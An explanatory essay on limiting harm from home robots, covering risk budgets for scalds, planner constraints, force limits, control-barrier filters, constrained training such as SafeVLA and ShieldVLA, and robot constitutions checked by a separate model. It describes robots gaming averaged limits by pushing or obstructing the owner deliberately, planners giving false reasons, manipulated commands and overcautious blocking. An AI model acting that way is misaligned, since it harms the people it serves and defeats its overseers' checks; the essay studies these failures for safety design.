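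Suppose you drive to the supermarket. You slightly delay other drivers, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child is born. That child will affect other people, so over the centuries your trip may cause many fatal accidents and prevent about as many. If harms count for more than benefits, the lives saved don't make up for the deaths.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to shaking a box of magic dice. You get $1 for shaking it, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills somebody. Anyone who holds the two beliefs should leave the box alone. But nearly everything we do resembles shaking the box, so the beliefs seem to imply that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and use it to argue against holding both beliefs in their usual form.

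A harm-averse robot could also conclude that it should do nothing if its causal model included everyone its errands might eventually affect. The expected harm would grow with the number of people, and if the designer had set the harm aversion, λ, high enough, the robot would never run an errand.

The argument has little force against a rule that protects only one owner, because it relies on enormous numbers of deaths among strangers, which such a rule ignores. An errand might still change when the mother crosses the road, for better or worse, so a harm-averse robot would have a slight reason to avoid the errand. But she also gets the tea and the steadying arm, and these predictable benefits could easily outweigh that reason.

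It also matters that the benefits go to the person who bears the risk. MacAskill and Mogensen rejected the reply that an act is justified if it improves somebody's prospects and leaves nobody's worse. They imagined an ambulance whose onboard AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cost more lives among the patients inside. They thought a town shouldn't use this ambulance even if it made every resident safer on average. The mother's case differs from the pedestrian's because she risks a scald for her own tea rather than for other people's benefit.

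The argument has more force against the broader rule recommended earlier, which protects everyone within the robot's reach. To limit that force, the manufacturer can count only injuries from the robot's body, the things it handles and the hazards it leaves behind, and exclude those that depend on strangers' later decisions. This boundary is a practical choice. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that harm can still count morally when it comes about through another person's actions, as when someone sells weapons to a dictator.

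Staying still can also do harm. In another of their examples, from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of somebody who will suffocate unless you move. A robot that froze while leaning on the mother would be in the same situation.

### A year of tea

Suppose each handover of hot tea has a 1-in-10,000 chance of scalding the mother, and the rule forbids any act with a chance of harm above 1 in 1,000. The robot brings her ten cups a day and takes each one back once to top it up, which makes 20 handovers a day and 7,300 a year. The rule permits all of them, because each carries only a tenth of the risk it allows.

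The chance of a handover without a scald is 0.9999. If the handovers are independent, the chance of a year without a scald is 0.9999^7,300, or about 48%. The chance of at least one scald is therefore about 52%, and the average is 0.73 scalds a year. A robot that only just met the limit would average 7.3 scalds a year.

If most scalds had one cause, such as a worn gripper, they would come in clusters. A year without any would then be more likely, but the average would stay the same.

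Over five years, the chance of at least one scald rises to about 97%. The earlier definition counts harm as intentional if the robot predicts that its action is practically certain to cause that harm. If "its action" could mean five years of serving tea, then serving her tea with ordinary care would come close to counting as intentional harm. The definition should therefore apply to single actions, with a separate limit for risks that build up.

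The manufacturer could repair the rule by tightening the limit per act, capping the total risk over a period, or making the limit depend on how bad the injury would be. Under the third option, for example, the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity score might not be allowed to exceed 0.001. On the earlier severity scale, where a bruise scored 1, a minor scald might score 5 and a serious burn 50.

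| Rule | Handovers permitted in a year | Chance of at least one scald |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit of 1 in 1,000 per act | All 7,300 | 52% |
| Limit per act tightened to 1 in 726,000 | None | 0% |
| Budget of 1% a year | 100, which lasts five days | 1% |
| Limit weighted by severity, if the tea can cause only a minor scald | All 7,300 | 52% |
| Limit weighted by severity, if the tea would cause a serious burn | None | 0% |

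A limit on the chance of harm per act is easy to check because the robot needs no record of its past acts. But it permits either every identical handover or none. To keep the chance of a scald below 1% over 7,300 handovers, the limit has to be about 1 in 726,000 per handover. This robot's risk is higher than that, so the limit would forbid every handover.

A budget accounts for repetition directly, and it resembles the cost limits that engineers use in constrained learning. It also lets the robot do a task more often when the task is made safer. If a lid reduces the chance of a scald to 1 in a million, the robot can serve tea all year and use only about 0.7% of risk.

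Philosophers have mostly disliked risk budgets. Tarsney thought it implausible that a risk could be permissible for one person but not for another merely because the second had used up a lifetime's "moral risk budget". Huemer pointed out that a court system trying millions of cases would exceed any sensible budget for punishing innocent people, however careful each jury was. He also asked whose acts should count towards the total. If other people's acts count, a robot may have to stop serving tea because a cleaner's spill has used up the budget.

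These objections are weaker for a home robot. The manufacturer can count only the robot's own acts and keep a separate total for each person, so the budget doesn't shrink as more households buy the robot. The manufacturer can also plan for the whole year and fit the lid on the first day, so that the robot doesn't use up the budget in five days of serving tea and have to stop until next January.

One probability threshold can't suit every injury, so the threshold should depend on severity. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button with a chance of killing one person that is just low enough to ignore. If you then learn that it might kill a million people instead, with the same probability, you should clearly reconsider pressing it. But a severity-weighted threshold applied to each act separately would still let a robot repeat a small risk of a minor scald all year.

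The budget and the weighting work better together. Huemer suggested weighting a possible violation by its probability multiplied by its seriousness. These products can be added, and the total is the same whether the robot carries two cups on one tray or makes two trips. With a budget of 5 points a year, the risk of minor scalds uses 7,300 × 0.0005 = 3.65 points, so the robot can serve all year. Tea hot enough to cause a serious burn would use up the budget in 50 days.

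The drawback is that a serious burn now counts the same as 50 bruises, and the prohibition is no longer absolute. A separate limit on the chance of serious injury from any one act would restore some of its strictness.

The robot should also compare its options. Lee-Stronach points out that if every available act exceeds the threshold, the threshold forbids them all, even if one is safer, and so gives no guidance. When the mother is falling, catching her and letting her drop may both be likely to bruise her, so the threshold should apply only to risk that the robot adds. A threshold also doesn't rank permitted acts. The robot may be permitted to hand over a cup with or without a lid, but it should use the lid if the mother doesn't mind.

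### Who should set the number

The manufacturer shouldn't set the limit alone, because a looser limit makes its robot faster and cheaper. The mother has a better claim to set it, since she bears most of the risk and drinks the tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a disagreement about choosing for someone else. Lara Buchak argues for using that person's own attitude to risk, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious than that person would be. When the risk is a minor scald, Buchak's approach seems right for an adult who can decide for herself.

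The cleaner is in a different position, because the tea may splash her but she doesn't get to drink it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thought it acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if this is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". The mother can't accept a risk on the cleaner's behalf, so a public safety body should set the limits for bystanders and for serious injuries.

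That body would also see the total harm across all households, which no single household sees. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argued that when there is risk, it can matter whether designers consider one person's choice or the combined effect of many. A 1% chance of a scald each year may look acceptable to the mother. But if 10,000 homes have the robot, about 100 people will be scalded every year, and the manufacturer can predict this before selling any.

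The fairest comparison is with the same job done without the robot. If the mother's husband makes the same 7,300 handovers a year and scalds her once every two years, his rate is 1 in 14,600, which is lower than the robot's. If she would otherwise lift the kettle herself with a bad tremor, the robot may be much safer. A household can't learn much from a few months without a scald, because confirming such low rates takes a very large number of handovers.

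People also accept small risks for modest benefits, such as cycling to the shops instead of walking to save half an hour. As a rough comparison, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, according to an estimate cited by MacAskill and Mogensen. At 0.73 scalds a year, the robot would hurt the mother that many times in about five years. Most scalds are much less serious than a car crash, but few families would keep a kettle that scalded someone that often.

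For the home robot, the limits might read:

> Do not take any single action that adds more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring anyone, or more than a 1-in-50,000 chance of injuring them seriously. Keep the total risk you add for each person within the published yearly limit. If two actions would do the job equally well, choose the one less likely to injure anyone.

The robot should warn the mother well before it reaches the yearly limit and offer her cooler tea or a cup with a lid. If it simply stopped bringing hot drinks, she would probably go back to lifting the kettle.

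## Enforcing the rule with numerical limits and constraints

A published limit of 1 in 1,000 protects people only if the robot enforces it. Engineers can build limits into the program that plans a task, a simulator that predicts the result of each movement, the motors, a filter between the policy and the motors, or the training that produces the policy. All five methods rely on things a computer can check, such as whether a cup has a lid or how fast an arm is moving, and not on why the robot chose an action. They can therefore prevent both accidental and deliberate scalds, but they may also block a rescue or allow a deliberate injury that stays within the limits.

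### Planning around forbidden conditions

A planning program takes an order and a description of the world, then searches for a sequence of actions that carries out the order. Those actions may also cause damage. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway, and a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

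To prevent this, they gave the planner two kinds of condition:

- A *dont-disturb* condition applies throughout the task. If it is true at the start, no action may make it false, whatever the robot's orders are.
- A *restore* condition may become false during the task, but the robot must make it true again by the end unless that conflicts with its orders.

The home robot could have the *dont-disturb* condition "the tea is cool or the cup has a lid" and the *restore* condition "the walking stick is beside the chair". It could then move the stick while vacuuming, as long as it put the stick back. If the mother should never be without her stick, the manufacturer should use *dont-disturb* for the stick too, even if this leaves some dust under the chair.

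Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's effects with every *dont-disturb* condition. Suppose it is considering warming some tea in the microwave, in a cup without a lid. Weld and Etzioni's planner has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow*: if the tea was already hot when the robot received the order, heating it adds no new violation, so the action can stay in the plan.
2. *Confront*: if only the high setting makes the tea hot, the planner commits to the low setting.
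3. *Evade*: the planner adds a step that puts a lid on the cup first.
4. *Refuse*: the planner leaves out the microwave and looks for another way to carry out the order.

The check is fast because it only compares a list of effects with a list of conditions. Weld and Etzioni preferred this check to giving the planner a numerical score for every outcome, because a planner that searches for the highest score may have to examine every possible plan.

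A set of *dont-disturb* conditions can never contradict itself, since the robot can satisfy all of them by changing nothing. But this depends on the assumption that only the robot changes the world. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the robot starts with complete and correct information, and that every action has a predictable result. None of these assumptions holds in a living room. The mother may reach for the cup while the robot is fitting the lid. If the robot is helping her out of her chair and "changes nothing" by letting go, it will drop her. Weld and Etzioni described relaxing the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important remaining problem.

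Another gap in the *disavow* response is that the planner has no reason to move a hot, open cup that the cleaner has put on the arm of the mother's chair. Weld and Etzioni considered making the robot stop other people from breaking the conditions too, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying. They also worried that such a robot might reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

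### Simulating each action first

A robot can cope better with a changing world if it keeps predicting what will happen next. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a robot they built with a *consequence engine*, a simulator that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and anyone nearby. The engine scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

In their example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole:

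| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Goes straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turns right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stands still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If all actions are equally safe for the person, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the one least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into her.

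Winfield and colleagues tested this with small wheeled robots, using one as the person and a marked area as the hole. Every half-second, the engine simulated about 30 actions, each up to ten seconds ahead. In every run with one endangered robot, the rescuing robot drove into its path and made it steer away from the hole.

The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at the same time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave the results of the 33 runs:

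| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

The rescuer had enough time to save at least one robot. But in the videos, it sometimes set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, and kept changing direction until it was too late to save either. It did better when small differences in timing or position meant that it detected the danger to one robot first.

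Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is reasonable for choosing whom to save, but the robot also needs to stick to its choice, and requiring that is much less controversial. If the robot had been allowed to change direction only when this would clearly prevent more harm, it would probably have rescued somebody in most of the 14 failed runs.

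The experiment was also much simpler than a home. A laptop ran the simulator, a tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the researchers programmed in the location of the hole. The engine assumed that the endangered robot would keep going in a straight line, and corrected small errors by predicting again every half-second. The mother, by contrast, might stop, turn round or sit back down. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments that applied the idea to humanoids, in which a robot kept a second humanoid, again in place of a person, from coming to harm.

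Better predictions wouldn't fix how the robot chooses. Suppose the engine gives a harm score of 5 to letting the mother walk on an icy path and 2 to holding her in her chair. The robot will hold her there, because its rule doesn't distinguish harm it causes from harm it allows, or give any weight to her wish to go out. Still, if the engine kept its scores, an investigator could check after an injury whether the robot had predicted it and which safer actions it had considered.

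### Limits on force, pressure and speed

Limiting how hard a robot can hit someone takes far less computing than simulating a collision. The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. If a robot traps part of someone's body, the specification allows a force of up to 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the hand and 160 on the forearm. A newton is about the weight of a small apple. For a brief blow to the hand or forearm, the limit is twice as high. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this material.

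The specification also limits pressure, using figures from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The force limits came from a separate review of earlier research.

An engineer can turn a force limit into a speed limit. Say the robot's arm moves like a 4-kilogram weight and traps the mother's forearm against a table, and her forearm gives like a spring that takes 40 newtons to compress by a millimetre. Leaving out the push from the motors,

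peak force = speed × √(mass × stiffness) = speed × √(4 × 40,000) = 400 × speed,

with speed in metres per second. To stay below 160 newtons, the arm can't move faster than 0.4 metres per second. A lighter arm could move faster, and padding would help too because it makes the contact less stiff.

These limits don't require the robot to recognise anyone or predict anything. A simple controller can enforce the speed limit even if the policy commands a faster movement. But the robot needs to know what it is holding, because pressure depends on the area of contact. A push of 20 newtons produces 2 newtons per square centimetre through a 10-square-centimetre pad, and 200 newtons per square centimetre through a 0.1-square-centimetre spoon edge.

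The mother also isn't one of those 100 healthy adults, and her skin may tear and her bones may break under forces that only begin to hurt a younger person. Her robot isn't an industrial robot either, and, as Jae-Seong Lee complained, the draft standard for service robots doesn't offer limits suited to the home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology.

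Contact limits also apply equally to helpful and harmful contact. If the mother weighs 60 kilograms, holding up half her weight takes about 290 newtons, well above the limit for a trapped forearm. A robot that keeps to the forearm limit can't hold her up by that arm, so the manufacturer needs a wide support around her body and separate limits for lifting. Contact limits also don't prevent the robot from harming her without touching her, for example by pouring hot tea into her lap.

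### Filtering unsafe commands

A *runtime filter* can deal with both the tea and the arm. It checks each command from the policy just before the motors receive it, and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. An emergency stop is a crude filter that can only replace a command with a stop.

A common design uses a *control barrier function*, h, which measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit. For example, h could be the distance between a hot cup and the mother's hand, minus a safety margin of 10 centimetres. The filter then checks that

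rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A negative rate means that the cup is getting closer, so the inequality limits how quickly it may approach.

With the cup 50 centimetres from her hand, h is 40. If α is 0.5 per second, the cup can approach at up to 20 centimetres per second. If the policy commands 60, the filter replaces that command with the closest one that satisfies the inequality, which slows the cup's approach to 20. The filter doesn't change any sideways motion. At 20 centimetres from her hand, the limit is 5 centimetres per second, and at 10 centimetres it is zero.

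The filter also has to account for the mother's own movement. If h is 10 and she reaches towards the cup at 15 centimetres per second, the filter allows the gap to close at no more than 5 centimetres per second, so the robot has to back away at 10. If a wall is behind the robot, it may have no safe command left. Engineers therefore have to choose h so that the robot slows down or changes course while it still can.

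A mathematical proof can show that the cup will never cross the margin, but only if the model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a guarantee needs three parts: a model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. If the robot mistakes the mother's hand for a cushion, the proof still holds for the model, but she can get scalded. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slow filter can also fail, because a correct command can arrive too late.

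The margin also prevents the robot from handing the mother the cup. For the last few centimetres, the engineer has to replace the margin with other conditions. These might be that the cup has a lid, the arm is moving slowly, and the robot keeps hold until she has a firm grip. The robot then needs a reliable way to tell when a handover has begun.

Filters appeal to people who work with *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions directly into movements. Because it is hard to predict what such a model will do in every setting, *VLSA* (2025) proposes adding a layer of explicit safety constraints that applies while the robot is running, without retraining the model.

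Enforcing the rule this way can make the robot less useful. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested an earlier filter, VisionCBF, in simulation. In one navigation task, it reduced the average safety cost per attempt from 13.2 to 1.22, but the share of attempts that reached the goal without a violation fell from 45% to 24%. In a fetching task, it reduced the safety cost from 14.1 to 6.34, and the share of attempts that succeeded without a violation rose from 15% to 18%.

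Blocking an action can also leave the danger in place. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) think, for example, that a robot that has to put an apple on a dusty plate should wipe the plate and carry on, not abandon the task. Their system tracks hazards, such as a tap the robot has left running, and gives the model instructions for dealing with them. This is much like Weld and Etzioni's *evade* response, except that a model recognises the hazard in a camera image.

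### How reward can outbid a penalty

Training can change the policy itself so it produces fewer commands that need filtering. The simplest way is to deduct points for injuries. In the earlier example, a 100-point penalty was too small to stop the robot from hurrying to gain 1 extra point, because hurrying raised the chance of a scald by only 1 in 200.

Raising the penalty to 300 makes the average loss 1.5 points, so the robot learns to slow down. But if customers complain about slow service and the manufacturer raises the reward for hurrying to 2 points, hurrying once again has a net benefit, averaging half a point, even though the penalty hasn't changed. The harm aversion in the formula from Richens and colleagues is also a fixed weight, so a large enough benefit can still outweigh the harm.

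An engineer can avoid this by limiting the cost separately. The *constrained* problem is to

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where E again stands for the average and d is the limit. Counting each scald as a cost of 1, a limit of d = 0.001 per cup allows an average of one scald in 1,000 cups.

Training programs often solve this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty, but one that changes automatically. The policy learns to maximise reward − λ × cost, where λ is the *multiplier*, and after each round of training the program adjusts it:

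new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − d)

The step size, η, sets how quickly the multiplier changes, and the program keeps the multiplier at or above zero. If the robot causes more scalds than the limit allows, the penalty for each scald goes up. If it stays within the limit, the penalty goes down, so that the robot doesn't become overly cautious.

For the tea, hurrying gains 1 point and adds an average cost of 0.005, so it pays whenever λ is below 200. Let η be 10,000, let slow deliveries cause no scalds, and start the multiplier at 145:

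| Round | Multiplier | Average gain from hurrying | What the robot learns | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 0.275 | Hurry | +40 |
| 2 | 185 | 0.075 | Hurry | +40 |
| 3 | 225 | −0.125 | Go slowly | −10 |
| 4 | 215 | −0.075 | Go slowly | −10 |
| 5 | 205 | −0.025 | Go slowly | −10 |
| 6 | 195 | 0.025 | Hurry | +40 |
| 7 | 235 | −0.175 | Go slowly | −10 |

After that, the robot hurries in one round out of five. If hurrying becomes worth 2 points, the multiplier rises to about 400 and the robot again hurries in about one round out of five. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to work out a new penalty.

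Real policies change more gradually than this, but Tayal and Nambi describe similar oscillations as a known weakness of the method. They matter because training has to stop eventually. If the manufacturer stopped after round 6, it would sell a robot that hurries with every cup and causes five times as many scalds as the limit allows. It should therefore measure the finished policy's scald rate rather than rely on the average during training.

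### SafeVLA and newer methods

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained training to a vision-language-action model. They started with SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks from millions of frames of expert demonstrations, and trained it further in simulated homes, where it had to find, pick up and fetch objects. They looked for situations that produced unsafe behaviour so that the training would include them.

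The robot was rewarded only for completing its task. The first version of the paper defined two separate costs. One was for disturbing objects unrelated to the task, with 1 point if the robot moved or turned one of them too far and 2 if it disturbed more than one. The other was for endangering the robot's own hardware, for example by repeatedly hitting walls.

SafeVLA reduced the total penalty for safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best previous method, while task success improved by 3.85%. Zhang and colleagues also reported that the worst unsafe behaviour fell to 1/35 of its previous level. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to be more careful without becoming less useful. But neither of those two penalties covers injuries to people, so a scald wouldn't count. A manufacturer would have to add penalties for burns, falls and crushing, and simulate people realistically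 enough for the robot to learn from them.

Tayal and Nambi tried to improve on SafeVLA by asking whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. A robot moving at full speed 20 centimetres from the mother hasn't hit her yet, but it may be unable to stop in time. They score each situation by the smallest safety margin that the robot would have from then on if it acted as safely as possible:

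V(s) = the highest value, over all policies, of the smallest future margin

Here, s is the situation, and a negative V means that a violation is unavoidable. The full formula also gives less weight to margins further in the future. A separate network, the *safety critic*, learns to estimate the margin that would follow each action. Where the critic predicts that the policy's action is safe, training optimizes only for reward. Elsewhere, it optimizes only for making the action safer, so extra reward can't make up for a less safe action.

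To train the critic without having people label every image, Tayal and Nambi used another model to rate how close the nearest obstacle was, whether the robot was heading towards it, and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre. They adjusted these ratings using a record of whether anything unsafe happened during each attempt.

The results across five simulated tasks were better than SafeVLA's:

| Task | SafeVLA, cost per attempt | ShieldVLA, cost per attempt | SafeVLA, safe successes | ShieldVLA, safe successes |
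|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple simulated car | 2.66 | 1.30 | 22% | 32% |
| Crossing a cluttered room | 14.6 | 6.90 | 34% | 54% |
| Navigating a home | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Fetching an object | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
| Reaching past an obstacle | 13.4 | 3.50 | 34% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions for these five tasks average about 47%, and their total cost fell by 55%. Even 47% is a substantial improvement, but about half of ShieldVLA's attempts to fetch an object still failed or involved a violation.

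They also tested whether the critic alone explained the improvement. In the cluttered room, they used the same critic to set an ordinary adjustable penalty. Safe successes fell from 54% to 33% and the cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80, so separating safety from reward seemed to help.

Another test used a simple signal for whether the robot had collided with something, instead of the detailed ratings. In the cluttered room, the cost fell to 2.80, but safe successes also fell, to 31%. The simpler signal might be better for a robot that carries boiling water, even if the robot fails to deliver it more often.

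Another problem is that a robot may have to do dangerous things to learn that they are dangerous. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses this by using a video model to predict how unsafe the robot's future actions would be, and training the policy against these predictions. A home robot could then learn from simulated scalds, provided that the video model predicted accurately how tea spills.

### Why an average limit is not a prohibition

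In the tea example, the robot hurries in a fifth of the rounds, and its average chance of causing a scald is exactly the permitted 1 in 1,000 per cup. Each hurried delivery, however, carries a 1-in-200 chance, five times the limit. Because the constraint applies to the average, it allows a dangerous act if enough safe ones offset it. A yearly risk budget has the same weakness unless each action also has its own limit.

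A policy that maximises reward will also use its allowance of harm where that gains the most reward. Suppose the robot may cause five bruises a year. In the earlier example, pushing the mother out of the doorway bruised her but saved 15 seconds. If nothing else saves more time per bruise, the policy that maximises reward is to push her on the five occasions when the delay would reduce its reward the most. These injuries would be intentional by the earlier definition, but the robot would stay within its limit.

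Setting d to zero would make the prohibition absolute, because costs can't be negative, and the robot could no longer serve hot tea. Training also can't confirm that the average cost is zero. A robot that scalds somebody once in every 5,000 cups on average has about a 14% chance of serving 10,000 simulated cups without a scald.

The limit may also stop working when the robot leaves the simulator, because nothing adjusts the multiplier after training if the cost rises. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours in the cluttered room, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6. ShieldVLA's rose only from 6.9 to 7.8, but it also runs without a filter after training. A manufacturer should therefore add a filter and contact limits even to a well-trained policy.

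### Controlling behaviour without a concept of intent

For most injuries, the manufacturer is better off leaving intent out of the limits and constraints. A burn needs the same treatment whether the robot threw the tea or tripped, and a lid on the cup helps in both cases. The manufacturer can measure speed and force before it sells the robot, while a test of intent requires somebody to choose alternative policies and work out what the robot would have done. The manufacturer also can't escape a limit of 160 newtons by designing a robot that doesn't model pain.

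But some of the acts people would most want to forbid involve very little force. The robot could pinch the mother's arm at 50 newtons whenever she tried to stand. It could move her stick out of reach every morning and put it back at the end of a long cleaning task, which would satisfy the *restore* condition. An engineer could add a limit for each of these acts once somebody had thought of it, but a robot that gained reward by keeping her seated might find another way to do so.

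A manufacturer could include part of the test of intent in training. Whenever the simulated robot pushed the mother in a doorway, the program could run the scene again with the doorway kept clear, whatever the robot did. If the robot did not push her in the second run, it had probably pushed her in the first to clear the way, and the program would record a separate cost with a limit of zero. This would slow training, and the robot might still learn to bump into her in ways the test missed. But it would remove the allowance for deliberate pushing without forbidding every accidental bump.

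Somebody would still have to list the outcomes the robot might be trying to bring about before the test could be used. Frightening the mother so that she stays in her chair is harder to list, because the robot could do it with a noise, a sudden movement or a false warning about the ice, and each would need its own measurement. The manufacturer could forbid all of them with one sentence in English.

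## Writing the rule in plain language and testing whether robots follow it

The rule might be written as "Do not hurt, frighten or obstruct your owner in order to control what she does." A robot constitution is a list of such sentences. Installing one takes very little engineering, because the manufacturer only has to add the text before every request to the model.

### How a model checks an instruction

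Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used constitutions to check instructions before a robot acts on them. They gave a model the constitution, a camera image, a sentence about the robot's job and the proposed instruction, then asked it whether the instruction violates the constitution.

In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged this as a violation, citing the relevant rule and the fire hazard of an unattended stove, and suggested turning the stove off first. With a similar suggestion, the home robot could put a lid on the cup and bring the tea instead of refusing.

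A written rule about fire hazards can be useful even if some models already recognise them. Different models have learned different things, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may lack some of this knowledge. People can also read a written rule, argue about it and change it. The daughter could add a line about her mother's nut allergy without retraining the model.

Sermanet and colleagues proposed placing a separate, guarded "safety brain" between the model that plans the task and the motors, to check the model's instructions. If the model checked its own instructions, anyone who tricked it into planning something dangerous might also trick it into approving the plan. The team hasn't built the whole system, but it tested the check on seven driving commands that other researchers had obtained by manipulating a model, such as commands to hit a pedestrian or ignore a stop sign.

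Without a constitution or any special prompting, the checking model caught five of the seven dangerous commands. It caught all seven when the prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the scene as real life. One generated constitution caught all seven without this extra prompting, while a nine-rule constitution from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, caught only five even with it. Seven commands are too few to show much, because a checker that misses a third of all dangerous commands would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

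The check also depends on what the robot can observe. If somebody tells the robot that the tea is cold and no sensor shows otherwise, the instruction to rinse the mother's hands with it may look harmless under any constitution.

### Generating rules from pictures

Asimov wrote his laws from the top down, starting with a general principle. Sermanet and colleagues worked from the bottom up, starting with ordinary video frames that robots and people had recorded:

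1. A model looks at a frame and proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The model invents several jobs the robot might be doing there, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each.
4. It writes rules that would prevent the bad ones.

The rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being" came from a picture edited to add a chainsaw to a table. The jobs invented for the robots matter because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing the table.

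This produces thousands of overlapping rules. The most successful way to combine them was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it wasn't already covered and didn't create an ethical conflict.

The researchers also used 338,265 injury cases from American hospitals in 2023. Their method can derive rules from such reports, but they used these ones to write test questions. The constitutions they tested came from other material, mostly the pictures. Rules from the pictures still helped with the injury questions. One generated constitution raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with human answers from 89.74% to 94.67%. The test had only 163 human labels, so the improvement amounts to about eight answers.

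Rules written this way have gaps, so Sermanet and colleagues had a model amend them. The model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, writes an amendment for it, and repeats the process until it finds no more exceptions. In their example, Asimov's First Law might prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the operation injures the patient. The amendment requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

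For the home robot, the model might start with "Do not hold your owner without her consent", then generate a case in which she falls and usefully add "unless she is falling". But it might instead add "unless holding her prevents a greater harm", which would let the robot keep her in her chair whenever the path was icy. Somebody therefore has to read the amendments, and Sermanet and colleagues wanted people to have the final say.

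### Short general rules and long specific ones

To compare constitutions, the researchers measured how often the model agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. They ran the model in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, where they prompted it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly following its constitution. The adversary mode tested how well the written rules could guide the model if its own values were corrupted.

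| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Short rules about being a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
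| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is therefore not the accuracy to expect from a robot working normally. In normal mode, the best constitution on this measure raised agreement only from 83.6% to 87.7%. Even that comparison slightly favours the constitution, because without one the researchers had to ask the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

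The larger gains came in adversary mode. A short rule about being good relies on the model's idea of goodness, so it works well until something corrupts that idea. Sermanet and colleagues contrast this with a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area", which a model can apply without any idea of good and bad. The same is true of "Keep a lid on hot drinks until she is holding the cup".

Amending the 32 rules raised their score from 68.7% to 80.6%. But Asimov's laws did worse in both modes after they were amended, probably because the amendments replaced flat prohibitions with exceptions that call for judgement.

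Long constitutions have drawbacks too. The highest-scoring one is about as long as a short novel, so few families would read it, and processing it before every action could slow the robot down. The 32 science-fiction rules scored only two points lower with about one twenty-fourth of the text. A manufacturer should probably accept the lower score to get rules that people can check.

Even a clear rule can block harmless actions. During a live demonstration on a video call, the model correctly rejected using a knife on someone's hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

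### When the instruction doesn't reveal the purpose

A rule about intentional harm is harder to check than a rule about fences, because an instruction may not state its purpose. If the planning model sends the instruction "hide the owner's walking stick so that she stays in her chair", the checker can detect that it breaks the rule. If the planning model sends "put the walking stick in the hall cupboard" for the same purpose, the checker can't distinguish the instruction from ordinary tidying.

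The manufacturer could make the planning model attach a reason to every instruction, but the stated reason may not be the real one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes an agent whose plans ignored the obstacles discussed in its written reasoning. The planning model's reasoning could likewise mention the mother's safety without influencing what the robot does.

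It would be safer to keep the general sentence and add specific rules for the acts it is most likely to miss:

- Keep her walking stick within her reach while she is sitting down.
- Do not warn her of a danger unless you have evidence of it.
- Do not touch her to make her move or stay where she is, unless she has asked for help or is falling.
- If she is in your way, ask her to move or go round.

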